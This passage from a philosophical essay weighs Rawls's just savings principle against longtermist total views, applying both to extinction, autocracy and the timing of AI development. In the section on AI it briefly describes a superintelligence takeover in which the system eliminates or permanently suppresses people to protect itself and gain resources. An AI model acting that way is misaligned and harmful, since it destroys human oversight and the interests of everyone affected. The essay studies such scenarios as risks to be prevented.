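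Experiments with unequal power could also lead to the permanent oppression that Porter and Gibbons count as an existential catastrophe. Barrett and Schmidt report that some longtermists worry surveillance and life extension could one day let dictators hold power for a very long time. People without equal votes might find it hard to end an experiment that went wrong.

### A generation that chooses to be the last

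Porter and Gibbons assume that the parties would want humanity to continue. Mogensen discusses a challenge from Johan Gustafsson in which the parties would choose to let humanity end. Suppose that the first generation can live at level 5 if it consumes everything and leaves no descendants. If it saves, it lives at 1 and a second generation lives at 13. The parties know that they exist whatever they choose, whereas the second generation exists only if the first has descendants. They can therefore infer that they are the first generation, and they choose to live at 5. Rawls's later test doesn't stop them, because they have no predecessors whose conduct they might regret. Arrhenius and Andersson report Stephen Gardiner's related objection that the test runs into problems when earlier choices determine how many generations there will be.

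Mogensen argues that this principle can stay on the parties' list even though it tells them who they are, because the veil should stop people from favouring themselves over others, and if this generation is the last, there are no others. The principle also doesn't have to single out one generation by name. It can be stated generally, as a rule that every generation is to save nothing and leave no descendants. Gustafsson and Mogensen also consider the objection that humanity never had a first generation. They answer that no sharp line separates our remote ancestors from the first people to whom justice applied, but that this doesn't show there was no first generation.

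Mogensen's own solution again treats the parties' choice as evidence about the history they belong to, not as a cause of it, so they can no longer infer that they come first. If they chose to leave no descendants, they could infer that they are the only generation and live at 5. If they chose to save, they might belong to the second generation and live at 13, which they may well prefer.

Whether the parties prefer to have descendants depends on how rich the second generation would be. Suppose the first generation lives at level 5 if it is the last, and at level 1 if it saves for a second. If the second generation would live at 13, and the parties think themselves equally likely to belong to either generation, saving gives them an expected level of 7, so they prefer to save. If the second generation would live at 8, the expected level falls to 4.5 and they choose to be the last. Parties who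 follow maximin choose to be the last in both cases, because the worst outcome is 5 without descendants and 1 with them.

Doubt about whether the second generation will exist also counts against saving. In one of Gustafsson and Mogensen's cases, saving leaves the first generation at 1 and gives only an even chance of a second generation at 13. The average is then equally likely to be 7 or 1. The expected average is 4, so the parties choose the option that guarantees them 5.

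If the parties maximise expected average well-being, as Gustafsson and Mogensen think they would, extinction does not count as bad in itself. If three generations of equal size have lived at well-being levels of 1, 3 and 5, a fourth of the same size living at 2 would raise the total from 9 to 11 but lower the average from 3 to 2.75. The average view therefore favours stopping after the third generation, even if a life at 2 is worth living and the total view favours having the fourth.

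Rawls's conception of society as a fair system of cooperation from one generation to the next may seem to rule out a chosen last generation more directly, but it doesn't do so by itself. Someone could argue that the parties are choosing terms for a continuing society, so they can't choose terms that would end it. But a theory can be about a continuing society without requiring that society to continue, just as the rules of chess are for people who are playing chess but don't forbid them to stop.

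One could add that a last generation betrays the ancestors who made sacrifices so that society would last. But that complaint would belong to the dead, and on Rawls's account their sacrifices were meant to let later people live under just institutions, as the last generation did.

Arguing that concern for the worst off favours extinction misapplies the difference principle. The argument is that some future people will probably have worse lives than anyone alive today, so ending humanity now would raise the level of the worst-off person who ever lives. But the difference principle covers the inequalities that a society's institutions produce. If it covered every action, it would forbid having almost any child who might end up among the worst off. Extinction also wouldn't make the worst-off future people better off, just as it wouldn't make happy future people worse off, because neither group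 would exist.

The two cases are not entirely symmetrical, however. According to Barrett and Schmidt, many political philosophers believe that we owe it to future people not to create them below some threshold of sufficiency, or in circumstances where others will violate their rights. Only someone who is born can complain about such conditions, or about anything else, so a generation that could offer its children nothing better might have a reason of justice to have none.

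### Disaster, childlessness and oppression

Suppose a laboratory negligently releases a virus that kills everyone. For a contractualist who looks for people with a complaint, the wrong lies in what happens to the billions of people alive at the time. They die early and often in pain, and those who see it coming also suffer dread and grief. Neither the lives that never begin nor the loss of civilisation as such adds to the wrong. Rawls's theory condemns the disaster on similar grounds, since it deprives everyone alive of their basic needs and liberties.

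Now suppose that the virus spares ten thousand people, whose descendants eventually rebuild. Barrett and Schmidt observe that injustice to people now alive may not explain why extinction would be much worse than a near-extinction from which humanity recovers. The savings principle makes the comparison stranger, because it gives the survivors' children a complaint that nobody has if the virus kills everyone. They will grow up without the courts, schools and capital that earlier people should have preserved for them. On the total view, extinction is far worse, because it also prevents all the good lives that would have followed the recovery.

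If the living chose to let humanity end, they would lose most of their grounds for complaint. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit imagines that people discover a way to live for a thousand years that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. If the choice is free and unanimous, it is hard to find anyone it treats unjustly.

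A real decline would probably be messier. The last children would still need schools, courts, and eventually someone to look after them, and the savings principle would require older people to provide for this. Some childless people might also have counted on others to continue their work or traditions. Brandstedt's proposed primary good, the sustainability of values, would give their loss some weight. But if everyone truly agrees to let humanity end, the principle gives no ground for objecting. A government also could not force people to have children without violating liberties that Rawls ranks above saving. It could still be wrong for humanity to end this way, because justice is only one part of morality. On the total view, the choice is wrong if the people never born would have had more welfare in total than the living gain from their own longer lives.

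Permanent oppression, by contrast, leaves victims in every later generation. Under the savings principle, a society acts unjustly if it could have passed on just institutions but let a tyranny replace them. The tyranny's subjects may owe their existence to the events that produced it, but on Reiman's answer they still have a claim to just institutions. Suppose that ten billion people in each of a thousand generations live under this tyranny at level 1, just above the point where life is worth living. On the total view, that future is better than one in which the last free generation peacefully decides to have no children, unless that generation gains an enormous amount by its choice. On Rawls's principle, only the tyranny wrongs anyone, and it wrongs all ten trillion of its subjects.

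## What the principle implies for priorities on AI risk

On the total view, with 10<sup>14</sup> expected future people, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth about 100 million lives. If only the 8 billion or so people now alive count, the same cut is worth about 8,000. The first figure is 12,500 times the second solely because it includes people who will never exist unless humanity survives.

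Rawls's just savings principle requires each generation to hand on just institutions and the means to sustain them. A generation can fulfil this duty, which sets no quantity to maximise and does not grow with the number of successors. If a society has a duty to keep its courts independent for the next generation, that duty is the same whether the generation will number 10 million or 20 million. On the total view, the effort would be worth roughly twice as much for the larger generation.

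Rawls's duty to preserve just institutions gives little guidance about probabilities. His savings schedule contains no rule for how much to spend on lowering the chance of losing those institutions from 2 per cent to 1. One could require a society to take reasonable care of them, as a trustee must with what she looks after for others, but Rawls did not supply that standard, and it would not produce an exact budget.

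### Extinction, autocracy and delay

Rawls wrote nothing about AI, and Porter and Gibbons mention it only in passing, so applying the savings principle to it requires inference.

If the savings principle is conditional on there being successors, human extinction caused by AI would wrong only the people killed. The principle would apply, however, if AI left people alive but powerless. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, describe a takeover by a superintelligence, a system that greatly outperforms humans at almost everything. It would have reason to eliminate people or suppress them permanently, to protect itself and gain resources. If the chance of a takeover were 5 per cent, and humanity lived on under the system's control in a fifth of those cases, the savings principle would bear on 1 percentage point of the risk, while the claims of people now alive would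 bear on all 5. The same precautions would often guard against both extinction and permanent suppression.

The principle applies most directly to AI that entrenches an autocracy. In Greaves and MacAskill's scenario, an authoritarian country develops superintelligence first and uses it to dominate the world. An AI police force prevents rebellion, an AI army makes a coup impossible, and before dying the ruler hands control to a system with the same goals. Letting this happen through carelessness would breach the principle, however rich the autocracy became. The duty plausibly also covers democracies that build such tools for their own use. Before they have an AI police force, they would need to limit who can command it, because their successors may be unable to.

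Suppose a rich country with secure institutions slows AI development by ten years, leaving its grandchildren poorer than they might have been. They have no complaint under the savings principle, since they still inherit everything it entitles them to. On the total view the lost decade matters, but a reduction in extinction risk often justifies it. If humanity has a million equally good years ahead, ten years are a hundred-thousandth of the total, so the delay is worthwhile if it cuts extinction risk by more than 0.001 percentage points. Both views can therefore favour caution. They disagree about delays that do not improve safety, which are wrong on the total view but permissible under the savings principle.

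That permission depends on just institutions being secure. The revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* suggests this means that a society has effectively realised all the basic liberties. If so, many countries may still owe their successors some growth. The principle also does not settle how a delay affects people alive now, some of whom may be waiting for a cure.

### Going faster for the sake of the worst off

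*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) argues for developing AI fairly quickly, largely for the sake of people waiting for a cure. Bostrom counts only the interests of existing people and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once would then raise average life expectancy unless the chance of its killing everyone exceeded about 97 per cent. Waiting can still be worthwhile if safety research is making progress, though in many of Bostrom's models the best delay is short. The old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier launch than healthy and comfortable people, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay further.

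Rawls ranked just savings above the difference principle, so it seems that a government may not rush AI to benefit today's poor if haste seriously endangers just institutions. Suppose a fast launch would double the incomes of the poorest but carry a one in ten chance of permanent autocracy, and waiting ten years would cut that chance to one in a hundred. If one in ten is more than a reasonable trustee would risk, the savings principle rules out the fast launch regardless of how much the poor would gain.

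Ranking just savings above the difference principle is less useful as an argument against risking extinction, because extinction leaves no successors to wrong. So a Rawlsian has to appeal to the claims of people alive now. Their basic needs and liberties also take priority over the difference principle, and launching an AI system that might kill everyone puts all of these at risk, including those of poor people who would rather delay the launch.

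Bostrom and Rawls also mean different groups by the worst off. Rawls identified the least advantaged by their prospects for primary goods such as income and opportunity over a whole life, and he set serious illness aside when he framed his principles. An elderly millionaire with heart disease has good reason to want an early launch of superintelligence, but the difference principle gives him no special priority. The principle would favour speed if speed helped the poor and threatened neither anyone's liberties nor the institutions that later generations will need. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that the best timeline overall depends on other important factors that the paper leaves out.

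### Where the principle gives little guidance

Rawls wrote the savings principle for a society's main institutions. It does not cover whether a philanthropist should fund AI safety or malaria nets, or whether a graduate should become a safety researcher or a development economist. Greaves and MacAskill apply strong longtermism to these choices. Rawls did think that individuals have a natural duty to help establish just arrangements, but only when they can do it "without too much cost to ourselves". Barrett and Schmidt suggest that longtermism, too, may be easier to defend for institutions than for individuals. A donor may have only a minute chance of making any difference, while a government may have a much better one. It is also less troubling to expect impartiality from a legislature than from a parent.

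A second difficulty is that Rawls had a single, self-contained society in mind and assumed that all its generations comply. These assumptions fit AI poorly, because a country that stops its own development is still exposed to systems that others build, and stopping might give an authoritarian rival the lead. Shulman and Thornley add in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that, other things being equal, the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to deploy. The savings principle gives countries a reason to negotiate a treaty, but it gives no guidance on what a country should do if the others won't sign.

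The veil of ignorance creates a further problem, because the parties may rely only on general facts that are well established and uncontroversial. Porter and Gibbons think that asteroid impacts, nuclear war and engineered pandemics qualify as existential risks on this test. They give misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human values) as an example of a risk whose status people still dispute. Their own argument requires only some non-negligible existential risk, but an argument for giving priority to AI requires that misaligned AI qualify as one.

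Expert estimates of the risk vary widely. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI causes extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Hubinger was giving a personal estimate and judged current models to be low-risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal.

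Rawls's parties could not adopt any of these numbers as an uncontroversial fact. They may not need to, because Rawls leaves the principles to be applied later by legislators, who know much more about their society. The parties could require every generation to take reasonable care of its institutions and let legislators decide whether AI endangers those institutions. This makes the principle usable, but the case for acting on AI then depends on evidence from outside the original position.

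### The stakes-sensitivity argument

A longtermist can accept that Rawls's principle states a duty but argue that the duty gives way when enough is at stake. The first premise of Greaves and MacAskill's *stakes-sensitivity argument* is that people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, no serious moral constraint forbids it, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. Emergencies support this premise, since in wartime people plausibly lose their ordinary freedom to enjoy luxuries or avoid danger. Greaves and MacAskill then argue that today's most important decisions meet all three conditions.

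Barrett and Schmidt apply a stronger version of the argument to institutions, in which very high stakes largely outweigh non-consequentialist considerations, including justice. Greaves and MacAskill had applied their version only to cases that involved no serious constraint.

Rawls could not accept the stronger version, because he thought that each person has an inviolability that "even the welfare of society as a whole cannot override". But he also thought it would be crazy for an ethical theory to ignore consequences, so his followers can't ignore the stakes. They can point out that emergencies such as wars end, and ordinary duties then resume. If the emergency is that humanity might have an enormous future, it will last for as long as that remains true, and justice could stay suspended for thousands of years. They can also question the size of the stakes. Even if we don't count the value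 of additional lives, extinction threatens 8 billion people. That is enough to justify emergency measures, but not every sacrifice that a figure 12,500 times larger would support.

Greaves and MacAskill's own version is harder to reject, partly because it need not conflict with Rawls. Once a society has done what justice requires, its citizens may spend its remaining resources on a grand project, and reducing extinction risk is a better project than most. The high stakes give citizens a reason to choose it, but do not entitle later generations to demand it as a matter of justice.

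### Improving a future that will happen anyway

Greaves and MacAskill concede that the value of preventing extinction may depend on controversial views such as the total view. They think AI is different because there could still be a vast population after a takeover or an entrenched dictatorship, perhaps mostly of digital minds, and on most views of population ethics it is good to make those lives go better.

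Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, argues more generally that the stakes are high even if we have no reason to create people, because vast numbers will probably live later anyway. Wilkinson compares two outcomes. In one, present people have great lives and a much larger number of future people have merely okay lives. In the other, present people have okay lives and future people have great ones. The second outcome can have more total well-being, a higher average and less inequality, so it is hard to deny that the second is better.

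A Rawlsian can agree that a future of very good lives is better than one of merely okay lives, but deny that justice requires us to bring it about. If the people with merely okay lives have just institutions, they have received what their predecessors owed them. If their lives are only okay because they live under a tyranny that earlier people could have prevented, the savings principle supports the longtermist. Greaves and MacAskill are therefore right that the case for work on AI does not depend on the total view. On Rawls's principle, however, that case rests on preventing injustice, so it gives no reason to prefer one just future to another.

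MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, sharpens this disagreement. It argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives may matter even more than making survival likelier. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and, if it does, will achieve a quarter of the future's potential value. The expected value is then 20 per cent of the maximum. Eliminating the extinction risk would raise it to 25 per cent, while doubling the value of the surviving future would raise it to 40 per cent. The savings principle supports this programme as far as it prevents AI-enabled tyranny, but does not require anyone to turn a just and comfortable civilisation into a nearly perfect one.

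### Very small claims

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Emma Curran raises a contractualist objection that does not depend on whether creating people is good. Curran assumes that the size of the future population is fixed and asks how strong each person's complaint would be. In one example, 100 million people each have a 0.005 per cent chance of developing a fatal disease. A pill would remove the risk and save 5,000 lives in expectation, but the same money would almost certainly cure Arthur, who already has the disease. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism compares complaints one at a time, and nobody facing a 0.005 per cent risk has a complaint as strong as Arthur's.

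One might answer on behalf of the 5,000 people who would otherwise die, whoever they are. Curran replies that this fails when everyone's risk is linked, as it is with AI, because the catastrophe would harm either everyone or no one, so there is no outcome in which exactly 5,000 people die.

The savings principle settles what each generation should receive from the one before, rather than comparing complaints in this way. It could therefore require a costly safeguard against autocracy even if the safeguard improved each future person's prospects only slightly. Curran's objection thus limits what we must do for the future more than Rawls's principle does.

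The contractualist objection is strongest against small contributions. In one of Greaves and MacAskill's illustrative figures, a 10,000-dollar donation cuts the risk of extinction by one in ten billion. Curran accepts that people can have stronger claims to interventions that change their chances significantly. If the risk from AI is 10 per cent, a treaty that halved it would improve each living person's chance of survival by 5 percentage points, a thousand times what the pill does for each patient. Strict contractualism might still favour Arthur, which looks like a problem for the theory. Curran discusses a similar case, in which a volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of destroying a city of 10 million. A government surely ought to protect the city, even if one patient goes untreated as a result. Curran suggests judging whole programmes of disaster prevention, which are likely to save somebody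 eventually, but doubts that this would justify typical longtermist projects.

Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, also rejects adding up welfare across people and concludes that we should concentrate on the near to medium term. Moreno contrasts malaria, which will certainly kill people soon, with misaligned AI, which may never affect anyone now alive. If Hubinger's estimate is even roughly right, misaligned AI is now a near-term problem too.

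### What people now alive have at stake

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. They consider a package of US measures against AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear war, costing less than 400 billion dollars over ten years. They estimate that it would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation. At 7 million dollars a life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is 1.27 trillion dollars. Discounting it at 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves 646 billion. About four fifths of that, or 517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone exceeds the package's cost.

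This calculation uses older estimates that put the combined risk of such a catastrophe at about 1.85 per cent per decade. The package would have to remove about one eighteenth of that risk. If AI alone carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction within a decade, removing a hundredth of that risk would be enough. A higher risk does not prove that the measures work, and their effectiveness is the least certain number in the calculation.

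Higher risk estimates also narrow the practical gap between moral theories. Greaves and MacAskill cautiously assume a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that a billion dollars of well-targeted spending would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes. With 10<sup>14</sup> expected future people, 100 dollars then does as much good as saving 100 lives. If we count only people now alive, and assume that the catastrophe would kill all of them, 100 dollars saves 0.008 lives, about a third of what Greaves and MacAskill credit to malaria nets. At a 10 per cent risk the figure becomes 0.8 lives, more than thirty times the figure for nets. A donor who accepts the higher estimate can therefore choose AI over malaria without first settling population ethics, as the lower estimate would require, provided that the money would prevent 1 per cent of catastrophes.

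The choice of theory still matters for measures that do little for the living. Shulman and Thornley's main example is a refuge in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. On the total view, the chance of recovery alone could justify enormous spending. The savings principle does not require a refuge just so that there will be people later, though citizens may choose to pay for one. Shulman and Thornley would leave that choice to ordinary politics, and calculate that if each citizen were willing to pay $5 a year, the United States would raise $1.65 billion a year. They think a strong longtermist policy would spend more, some of it at the expense of pensions and medical care, but would reduce existential risk only slightly further, because governments would already have funded the best measures.

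The choice of theory also matters for a tyranny that might begin long after today's voters have died. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, a harm a century away counts for less than one eight-hundredth of the same harm today, so a standard cost-benefit analysis would nearly ignore it. Neither Rawls's principle nor the total view would do so, but they may disagree about whether preventing tyranny is more urgent than preventing extinction. Suppose a government faces equal risks of permanent autocracy and of painless, voluntary extinction. If life under the autocracy would be worth living, the total view would have the government remove the extinction risk first, while the savings principle would have it start with the autocracy. An AI that might kill everyone by force is a different case, because people now alive have their own claim to protection, and the savings principle does not rank that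 claim below what they owe their successors.
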